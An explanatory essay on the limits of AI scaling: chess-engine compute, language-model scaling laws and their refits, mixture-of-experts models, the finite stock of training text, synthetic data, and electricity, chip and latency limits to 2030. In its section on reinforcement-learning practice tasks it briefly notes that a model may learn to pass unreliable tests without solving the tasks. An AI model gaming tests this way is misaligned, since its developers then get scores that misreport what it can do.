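In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 specialised chess chips that examined 200 million positions a second. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimates how little computing power a modern program would need to match Kasparov. Hippke ran 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, versions of it slowed by limiting how many positions they could search, and older programs. Stockfish's rating fell to Kasparov's 2850 at 68 million instructions a second. An Intel 486 processor from 1994, the kind found in an ordinary desktop computer, could run 70 million.

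Hippke never ran the program on a real 486, and he gave the slowed versions more memory than an old machine might have had. He estimates the error in his computing figures at 20%, and certainly below 50%. An error of that size hardly matters, because better software has cut the computing needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano then offered a prize for related experiments in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* New programs might be better mainly because programmers tuned them for new machines. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tested part of this by giving Stockfish 3, from 2013, more computing until it could match Stockfish 13, from 2021. It needed 32 times as much, so improvements to the program were equivalent to about 54% more computing each year. Over the same period, affordable processors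 became only 8 times faster at running Stockfish, or about 30% faster each year.

With 8 times as much computing, the old program gained 189 rating points, close to the 219 that Thompson and colleagues' regression predicts. But that was only 30–50% of the gap between the two versions, depending on which ratings Hippke used. His games were very short, and the result may differ for longer ones. Still, it suggests that the regression is about right on how much a tenfold increase in computing helps but greatly overestimates computing's share of the progress.

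Better methods were easy to miss in the historical data because they arrived gradually. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the best program's rating never suddenly jumped by more than ten years of normal progress between 1984 and 2018, and that the only notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years. Chess programmers were still finding substantial improvements more than half a century after the first programs, which is evidence against the premise that the easy improvements soon run out.

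But the benefit of better methods also depends on hardware. Stockfish's advantage over older programs shrinks on the even slower 386 computers, because so few calculations limit what a program can do. Hippke expects diminishing returns from further work on software for old machines and guesses that the total advantage from software improvements will stay below a thousandfold, the upper end of what he measured.

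## Parameters and the scaling laws of language models

BP's records couldn't separate the effect of computing from the effect of time. Developers of language models can avoid this problem by training hundreds of small models, varying one input at a time and measuring the loss. Two teams did this in 2020 and 2022 and fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to their results. Companies can use these formulas to estimate how well a large model will predict text before they pay to train it.

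### OpenAI's power laws

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. As long as the other inputs were plentiful, the loss followed a power law in each one, with these exponents:

| Input | Exponent | Loss after doubling the input | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase that halves the loss |
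|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | −0.076 | 5% lower | 16% lower | 9,000× |
| Tokens | −0.095 | 6% lower | 20% lower | 1,500× |
| Compute | −0.050 | 3% lower | 11% lower | 1,000,000× |

If developers enlarge a model without adding training text, the returns shrink faster than the power law predicts. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text to avoid this.

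"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also recommended how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Ten times as much compute called for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text, and the paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." Developers took the advice, and within two years of GPT-3, the largest model of the same kind had three times as many parameters (530 billion) but was trained on slightly less text.

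Kaplan and colleagues knew that their laws couldn't hold forever. If models were trained as they recommended, the amount of training text would eventually grow too slowly for the loss to keep falling as the compute law predicted. They expected the laws to fail by about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They recommended instead that parameters and text grow in equal proportion, so that ten times as much compute would go into a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much text.

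Most of Kaplan's models were much smaller, but part of the disagreement came from the training schedule, which makes large adjustments to the parameters at first and smaller ones later. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, however much text it covered. The losses they measured partway through a run were therefore higher than a shorter run would have reached with a schedule suited to its length, and this distorted the comparison between model size and amount of text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites later work on another difference: Kaplan's parameter counts left out the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers, which is a large share of a small model.

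Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens of text. They used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60%.

They also summarized their experiments in one formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

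loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term, 1.69, is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor. It corresponds to giving the correct token a geometric average probability of about 18%. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which limits how much of the structure of language the model can represent even with perfect training. The third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text.

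### An infinitely large model

The formula gives a direct answer to the question of whether parameters help without limit. Suppose a developer keeps Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and makes the model larger and larger:

| Parameters | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total, including 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 0.084 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |
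| 7 trillion | 0.017 | 0.163 | 1.87 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.163 | 1.85 |

The number of parameters can keep growing, but with the amount of text held fixed, even an unlimited number would lower the loss by less than 0.09. Training the original 70-billion-parameter model on ten times as much text would lower its loss almost as much, to 1.86.

The existence of a ceiling doesn't depend on the details of the Chinchilla formula. In the formula from Kaplan and colleagues, the loss also approaches a value set by the amount of text as the model grows. The ceiling's position is less certain. Chinchilla's formula adds the loss from too few parameters to the loss from too little text, while Kaplan's lets the two interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two approaches, and on one large set of training runs, its errors when extrapolating to larger models are about a third of those from Chinchilla's formula.

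### The refit

The published numbers were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart. Their best fit was:

loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. One of the lead authors confirmed this. Rounding 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error, changing the text term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

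The refit barely changes the estimated benefit of extra parameters. It predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for an infinitely large model trained on the same text, so adding parameters can still lower the loss by at most about 0.08. Using the original formula, the blogger Dynomight attributed over 80% of GPT-3's avoidable error (the loss above the floor) to limited text in *First principles on AI scaling*, but the refit lowers that share to 69%.

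The original formula also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues had found by two other methods and used for Chinchilla. The refit gives about 20, so the practical advice did not change. But Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with the data at 10²⁶ FLOP, so the advice is only a rough guide for large models.

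*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that there is no generally accepted explanation of why the loss follows a power law. Extrapolations therefore rely on the pattern having held so far, which is reasonable for a step or two beyond the data but not for a million-fold increase.

### A million times the compute

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord says he thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from these laws. He notes that in OpenAI's chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a million-fold. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the required compute rises as the 20th power of accuracy, the parameters as the 13th and the amount of text as the 11th. Computer scientists rarely see exponents above 3 in problems they consider tractable.

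GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 used about 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Each was visibly better, but Ord says we would hope for that in any field after putting in 70 times the resources. Under Kaplan's compute law, a 70-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 19%. Ord accepts that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three a year, but argues that this shifts the curve without making it less steep.

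The million-fold figure depends on measuring the loss from zero, which no model can reach. With a floor of 1.82, halving a loss of 3 isn't expensive but impossible. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the floor might be a more meaningful measure, and on that measure scaling looks much better. If developers divide compute between parameters and text in the best proportion, the Chinchilla formula gives:

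avoidable error ∝ compute^(−αβ/(α+β))

where α and β are the exponents for parameters and text. The refit puts the combined exponent at −0.178, so halving the avoidable error takes about 50 times as much compute. The original numbers give about 90 times, in line with Dynomight's estimate that halving it would raise the cost of a training run from $2.5 million to $230 million. Each GPT generation was therefore about as large a step as it takes to halve the avoidable error.

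This weakens Ord's most striking number but not his main conclusion. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving the remaining error takes a million times the compute, and that after two more halvings it is "probably" game over. Measured from the floor, a million times the compute would halve the error three or four times instead of once. Each halving would still take 50 to 90 times as much compute as the last, so steady progress by this route needs exponentially growing compute.

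Ord adds that Chinchilla's results look even worse than a power law because the loss curve bends away from a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A floor on the loss would bend the curve even if the avoidable error followed a perfect power law, so the bend is weak evidence that scaling itself is getting harder.

### What a lower loss is worth

Ord accepts several objections to his own argument. Progress has been impressive per year, though not per dollar. The people who bet on scaling saw that a big company could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before, and that it would be worth the money if the result could eventually do much of the world's work. Revenue may also rise faster than accuracy. If each model earns enough to pay for the next, a developer can keep scaling until it runs short of something money can't quickly buy, such as electricity or text.

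A commenter in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* interprets OpenAI as arguing that the value of its models grows exponentially along with their costs. The scaling laws can't be used to determine whether that is true, because they don't relate loss to revenue.

Loss is a poor guide to usefulness. The Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of under 3%, yet Chinchilla made about a fifth fewer mistakes on MMLU. Scaling can also lower a model's loss for a long time without teaching it to prove anything new, because a model trained on web pages can lower its loss by predicting celebrity gossip and forum posts as well as mathematics. Developers therefore choose text that resembles the work they want done, which can make a small model more useful than a much larger one trained on ordinary web pages. The formula can't predict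 the benefit of choosing a better mixture of text, because it holds for only one mixture at a time.

### What has to go right

Researchers could make models bigger long before 2020, but doing so usually didn't help much. Smooth scaling curves appear only when many other parts of the system already work, starting with the training objective. A model that sorts pictures into categories can ignore most of what is in them, but almost anything a language model learns about a text can help it predict the next word. The text must also contain increasingly rare and complicated patterns that aren't just noise, or a larger model will have nothing left to learn.

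A model's design has to let information pass through dozens of layers without fading or growing out of control. This required several inventions, including connections that carry information around a layer as well as through it. Researchers also needed better procedures for adjusting the parameters, because the simplest ones stall on large models. Once a design works, its exact shape matters little. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only a few percent.

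Finally, training has to run on thousands of chips without serious bugs, and some bugs show up only at scale. If a programming mistake gives the model a faint hint of the word it is supposed to predict, a small model may never learn to use the hint, but a large one learns to rely on it and then fails in use, when the hint is missing.

A small mistake in Kaplan's adjustment schedule helped persuade the whole field to build models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Scaling therefore takes a lot of research. As with Moore's law, people have to keep solving new problems to sustain the predicted rate of improvement. Reinforcement learning doesn't yet have a widely accepted public formula for predicting that rate.

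### Why developers don't simply add parameters

A larger model costs more every time someone uses it. Running a model takes two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training, but a popular model may process far more tokens in use than in training. Developers therefore have a reason to train a smaller model on more tokens than is optimal under Chinchilla's rule.

According to the refit, a model with 35 billion parameters, half as many as Chinchilla, could match its loss by training on about 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take 30% more compute, but running the model would take half as much per token. The smaller model would therefore take less compute overall once users had put about 2.5 trillion tokens through it.

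Training costs limit size as well, because a larger model needs more text to make good use of its parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on 21 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the chip prices used earlier for GPT-3, that would cost about $180 million. A model ten times larger would need ten times as much text, and there may not be that much good text. It would also need a hundred times as much compute, which would cost around $18 billion.

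Memory is the most immediate constraint on the number of parameters. A chip must fetch each parameter from memory to use it, so a company has to keep the whole model loaded on its chips for as long as it offers it to users. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models avoid part of this problem. In the models that Kaplan and Hoffmann studied, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead divides most of its layers into many separate blocks, called experts. For each token, a small component, the router, scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs. Different tokens go to different experts, so the model can store far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

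Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its router selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, according to Kimi (2026), and Kimi's model card lists 104 billion active parameters per token. The share of parameters that are active (3.7%) is larger than the share of experts selected (1.8%) because some parts of the model run for every token.

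At the same chip price and utilization, running all 2.8 trillion parameters would cost about $8 in compute per million tokens, while running 104 billion costs about 30 cents. Real costs are higher because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, but the 27-fold difference gives a rough idea of how much the design saves.

Using only some of a model's parameters for each token also makes training cheaper. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes K3's predecessor, which has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly $4 million at the same prices. Using every parameter for each token would have cost about $130 million.

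Total parameter counts have therefore become a poor measure of how much compute a model uses. Neither 2.8 trillion nor 104 billion is clearly the right value for N in the Chinchilla formula. Early evidence suggested that adding experts helped less as models grew, though Hoffmann and colleagues warned that those experiments might have underestimated the benefit because they kept the amount of text fixed. Kimi claims that K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but it credits the gain to design changes, training methods and data together, so the contribution of the experts is unknown.

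Memory remains a limit, because the model may use any of its experts for the next token. Even at 4 bits per parameter, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, and Kimi recommends running it on at least 64 closely connected chips. Using experts doesn't remove the need for text either. K2 used less than half as many parameters per token as Chinchilla, but it trained on eleven times as many tokens.

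## The stock of training text

Human writing is the most clearly finite input to AI. The stock grows by a few percent a year, while the amount of text used to train a leading model has more than doubled each year.

### Counting the public web

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock from the size of Google's index. They put the index at about 250 billion web pages with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token takes up about four bytes:

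250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The number of pages could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Allowing for uncertainties like this one gives a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too poor to be worth training on. Drawing on other researchers' filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers can use 10–40% of it once they have removed duplicates. They also credited repetition with stretching the usable text by up to five times, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. With 20% usable and a factor of four for repetition:

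510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

Epoch AI's main estimate of the stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. About a quarter of the total is distinct text, and the rest is repetition.

Villalobos and colleagues forecast when developers would use up the stock of text. They expected the stock to grow by 0–10% a year, while the largest training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year and stood at 10–15 trillion tokens in 2024. They combined the trend in training sets with a projection based on compute. Their median forecast was that the stock would run out in 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. Training a model on the whole stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 2,500 times as much as GPT-4.

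The range of dates is surprisingly narrow for a stock that is known only to within a factor of ten. The reason is exponential growth. If developers keep the number of tokens per parameter fixed, as Chinchilla's rule recommends, the amount of text grows with the square root of compute. When compute grows fivefold a year, text use grows √5, or 2.2-fold, and a tenfold reserve lasts:

log(10) / log(2.2) ≈ 3 years

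A tenfold error in the size of the stock therefore moves the date by only about three years.

### What recent models train on

By Epoch AI's count, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion a year later, which matches the 2.4-fold growth in the forecast. Another year at the same rate would have brought the largest training runs to 86 trillion tokens, but the developers who disclose their figures have fallen well short. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion for its model, and *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, four times as many as for any other model, but doesn't explain the figure.

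The slowdown is weak evidence of a text shortage. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model, took about 10²⁵ FLOP, half as much as GPT-4 in 2023, so compute may have limited the run before text did.

New writing adds little to the stock. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on an Nvidia model, lists 173 billion tokens of fresh code from the programming site GitHub, equal to about 0.5% of the amount DeepSeek used. Developers can also pay for access to existing text that isn't on the open web, and DeepSeek names public and licensed data as its two main sources.

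If text use grows 2.2-fold a year from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens in mid-2026, it will reach 300 trillion in early 2029. It would reach 100 trillion in late 2027 and 1,000 trillion in 2030. All three dates fall within the forecast range, so nothing has contradicted the forecast yet. But the companies with the most compute generally don't publish the size of their training sets, and may be much closer to the limit.

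### Why mixture-of-experts models need more text

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the limits of AI scaling, argues that mixture-of-experts models will reach the data limit sooner than ordinary ones. They use less compute per token, so training them with the same compute budget uses more text.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. With the same training compute, a model that used all its parameters for each token and followed Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have about 280 billion parameters and train on 5.7 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on almost six times as much text.

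If both developers got a hundred times as much compute and kept the same ratio of text to model size, each would need ten times as much text. The ordinary model would train on 57 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model would need 330 trillion, more than the estimated stock. If the amount of training text used grows 2.2-fold a year, DeepSeek's model would reach the limit about two years before the ordinary one.

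The experts account for only part of this gap, because developers also train on extra text to make a model cheaper to run. A company short of text could instead use more parameters per token. It would lose some of the savings in compute, so the shortage would raise its costs before it stopped progress.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to get more out of a limited stock of text is to train on it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to find out how much this helps. One of their largest models, trained with four passes over 44 billion tokens, ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

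They fitted a formula in which each repetition is worth a little less than the one before:

effective text = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15))]

U is the amount of distinct text, and r is the number of passes after the first. The constant 15 sets how quickly repetition loses its value.

| Passes over the text | Worth, as a multiple of the distinct text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
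| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

According to the formula, a developer who could repeat the text forever would do no better than one with 16 times as much text. Most of that gain takes disproportionate compute. For example, going from 16 passes to 40 takes 2.5 times the compute but adds only 42% to the effective text.

Even these values may be too generous. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) directly compared training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A token seen for the second time was worth 87–102% as much as a new one. But the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. By then, all the passes together were worth roughly 3 and 5.5 times the original text, respectively. Villalobos and colleagues already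 made a similar allowance for repetition, so developers can't add this gain to the 300 trillion.

Too much repetition can also do harm, which the earlier formula doesn't allow for. In about a quarter of the cases that Chai and Xiong could check, the repeated run ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. The problem gets worse as models grow: with the text fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. The exact numbers may not carry over from these small models to large ones, but the trend is discouraging for anyone hoping to train a much larger model on the same text.

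Developers already repeat their best training data. The data table in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) counts one specialised dataset of 271 billion tokens five times and several sets of synthetic code twice. Code can also replace some ordinary text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code could double the effective amount of text, even for models tested only on ordinary-language tasks.

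### Getting more from a fixed text

Repeating training text becomes harmful when the model starts to memorise it, and better training methods can delay this. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used only 200 million tokens and investigated how low the loss could go with unlimited compute.

With the usual methods, more passes and more parameters both stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With stronger weight decay, the loss fell steadily as the model grew, towards a projected floor of 3.43.

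Next, they trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters each gave a lower loss than a single model could reach at any size. One explanation is that each model learns different patterns in the text by chance. With the usual methods, matching the projected loss of the best combination of these methods would take 5.17 times as much text.

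Users don't have to run all those models. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate eight models, and it kept 83% of the benefit.

This method does trade compute for text, but the 5.17 figure depends on extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models. DeepSeek also used about 165,000 times as much text as the experiment did. Kim and colleagues expect the gain to persist with more data, and a smaller test gives this some support. In further training on mathematics, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the standard one did with 73 billion. If developers could get the full fivefold gain at the largest scale, it would delay the exhaustion of training text by about two years.

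### Text written by models

Models can produce enormous amounts of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. The dispute is over whether such synthetic text can replace human writing as training data.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that developers were not using synthetic data to increase the volume of training text, and probably couldn't. They thought developers were using it to fill gaps in areas such as mathematics, code and languages with little written material.

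*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that adding synthetic legal text to a smaller Nvidia model's training data raised its average score on a set of legal questions from 64.6 to 74.7. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia translated English documents into Indian languages. Making Indian-language text 10% of the training mixture brought substantial gains, while larger shares added less and less.

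But developers now use synthetic data for volume too. For Arcee's Trinity Large, the company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens, equal to about 40% of the 20-trillion-token mixture it prepared. Most of this was web text that a model had rephrased, for example as questions and answers or in the style of a lesson. Nvidia had previously rephrased only the best web pages. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it rephrased the next-best pages and produced 2.1 trillion tokens, with the stated aim of getting more unique, high-quality data.

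The claim about what developers do is therefore out of date, but the claim that synthetic text can't replace human writing has held up better. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes experiments with over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. When there was plenty of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss 5–10 times faster than natural text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than natural text, and synthetic textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss.

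A likely reason is that rephrasing shows the model the same facts again without the exact wording that encourages memorising. Rephrasing is therefore a better form of repetition, but developers still need human text to rephrase. Generating text from earlier model output is riskier, because the results can become increasingly uniform and unrealistic over several rounds. DeepSeek filters mass-produced pages out of its web data for this reason. Checking quality automatically is also difficult. After Nvidia began training Nemotron 3 Nano, it found that its quality filters had given high scores to uninformative translations, including advertisements.

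Synthetic data can go beyond its source when a program can check the answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games, because the rules determine who won. A program can also check a proof, or check code by running it, but there is no comparable check for whether an essay is insightful.

### Pictures, video and private messages

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens of text and its videos to 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the 510 trillion tokens of unfiltered web text would make the stock about four times as large. If the amount of data used for training grows 2.2-fold a year, the larger stock would run out less than two years later than the text alone, even if a model learned as much from a token of video as from a token of writing, which is doubtful.

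Social media and messaging apps each hold roughly another 1,000 trillion tokens of text. Using this text would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half, but it would gravely violate people's privacy. No single developer could get all of it, because rival companies control the platforms. Scientific instruments produce far more data than people write, including millions of terabytes of genetic sequences a year, but it isn't clear how much a language model could learn from that data.

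### What compute can buy

Paying people to write is far too expensive a way to add training text in bulk. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. At $300 billion, that is about $3,000 per million tokens, while a model like Kimi K3 can generate a million tokens with roughly 30 cents of compute. The human cost is based on wages of about $10 an hour, so text from a specialist paid $100 an hour would cost ten times as much, even at the same typing speed.

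Expert work makes more sense where a small amount can yield a lot of training, as in reinforcement learning. An expert might write a programming task and tests that check whether a solution is correct. Together these form a practice environment where the model can make as many attempts as the developer will pay for. If experts wrote 100,000 tasks and a model made 1,000 attempts at each, using 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model would generate a trillion tokens of practice from a set of tasks small enough for people to write.

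The model learns nothing from these attempts if it always solves the task or never does, because the tests then can't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new tasks at the right difficulty as the model improves. Models can help write these tasks, but the tests have to be reliable, or the model being trained will learn to pass them without solving the tasks.

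Developers can therefore use compute to rephrase text, generate solutions that a program can check, give models practice on existing tasks, and make several useful passes over the same writing. Compute can't supply facts that nobody has recorded or the outcomes of experiments that nobody has run. Expert judgment on questions without a checkable answer still has to come from people, and developers can pay for only a little of it compared with the trillions of tokens they took from the web.

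## Chips, data centres and electricity

Developers can use compute to stretch a limited stock of text, but only if their supply of compute keeps growing. The amount used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. By comparison, the number of mobile phones doubled each year at its fastest, in the 1980s, and installed solar capacity grew 1.5-fold a year in the 2000s. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examines whether fourfold growth could last until 2030, which would mean training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Besides data, the paper considers three possible limits: electricity, chip production and latency, the delay while chips wait for each other's results.

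### Electricity for one training run

Meta trained Llama 3.1, its largest model in 2024, with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so the run needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it needs. Chips would do four times as many operations per joule, 8-bit arithmetic would double that again, and developers would spread the work over three times as many days:

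27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW

That is about 6 gigawatts (GW), while US power stations produced 477 GW on average in 2023. Only the first of the three changes can continue for long. Shorter number formats can bring little further gain, as Nvidia's chips showed. Developers are also unlikely to let a run last more than a year, because better methods would overtake it. Without shorter formats and a longer training time, the run would need 34 GW.

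To estimate the supply of power for a single training run, Epoch AI assumed that the capacity of US data centres would grow from 40 GW to about 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW of this, leaving 30 GW. One company might control a third of the remainder and devote 80% of its share to the run, which gives 8 GW. This estimate is fragile because it subtracts one large forecast from another. If other uses grew 11% a year instead of 8%, both of which are within the range of forecasts, the company would have 5 to 6 GW for the run. Epoch AI's final range was 2 to 45 GW.

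A single site would probably supply only 1 to 5 GW, so the largest training runs might have to use several data centres connected by optical fibre.

### Chips and their memory

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would also take almost 20 million H100s, or newer chips with the same total computing power. One company can probably get only about a fifth of the world's supply, so that supply would have to be about 100 million. Forecasters expected Nvidia to ship up to 2 million in 2024.

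The scarce parts of AI chip production were high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor) and packaging (the step that joins the two). Processors were not scarce, since two million H100s would use only about 5% of the capacity that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, had for that manufacturing process. TSMC was on course to more than double its packaging capacity during 2024. Memory companies expected to double or triple their output of high-bandwidth memory, but much of the increase came from converting factories that made ordinary computer memory. Once they run out of factories to convert, they have to build new ones.

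Epoch AI expected production of AI chips to grow by 30–100% a year. In its middle estimate, a single developer could train on the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2030, enough for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Memory and packaging were still the bottlenecks in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Supply remained tight in 2026, when hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30%. But production can also rise quickly. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

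### The delay that more chips can't remove

Latency limits training in a way that buying more chips can't fix. A training run handles text in batches and adjusts the parameters after each one, so a batch can't start until the previous one has finished. Each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards to make predictions and then backwards to work out the adjustments. Dividing the arithmetic among more chips shortens each step, but the chips still have to exchange results before the next step can begin.

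For chips in the same server, Epoch AI put the minimum delay at about 14 microseconds for each multiplication of two blocks of numbers. A layer needs four of these multiplications in each direction, so a batch takes at least 110 microseconds per layer. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 700 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, in batches of 60 million tokens (GPT-4's rumoured batch size):

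number of batches = 700 trillion × 20 / 60 million ≈ 230 million

To finish training in nine months, the developer has to process each batch in about a tenth of a second, which is enough time for about 850 layers at 120 microseconds per layer. Epoch AI estimates that this is about the largest model that could be trained in time, and that training it would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The limit falls to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP if chips in different servers have to exchange results at every step, because signals between servers take longer.

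Larger batches would help, but beyond a certain size, adding text improves the adjustment very little. Researchers don't know how quickly that size grows as models get larger.

A training run can be split between distant data centres because they only need to exchange adjustments to the model once per batch. Two trips around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre take 110 milliseconds, which allows 240 million batches in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The volume of data is a bigger problem than distance, since sending the adjustments for a 16-trillion-parameter model through a single network switch would take about five seconds. Companies can solve this by paying for more switches and fibre.

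The estimates for 2030 were:

| Limit | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity from sites across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that electricity would be the first obstacle to larger ones, followed by chips. If runs reached that size in 2030 and kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach the latency limit between about 2032 and 2035, unless engineers found faster ways to connect chips.

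### The share hidden in the 2030 forecast

A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest models at the time. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. A thousand times that is 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 2.5 times the earlier projection.

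However, *AI in 2030* also expected the computing power of all the world's AI chips to grow only 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold in five years. Training runs could grow faster than that because each one used only about 2.5% of the world total while it was running. The two projections together imply how large that share would become:

2.5% × 1,000 / 64 ≈ 39%

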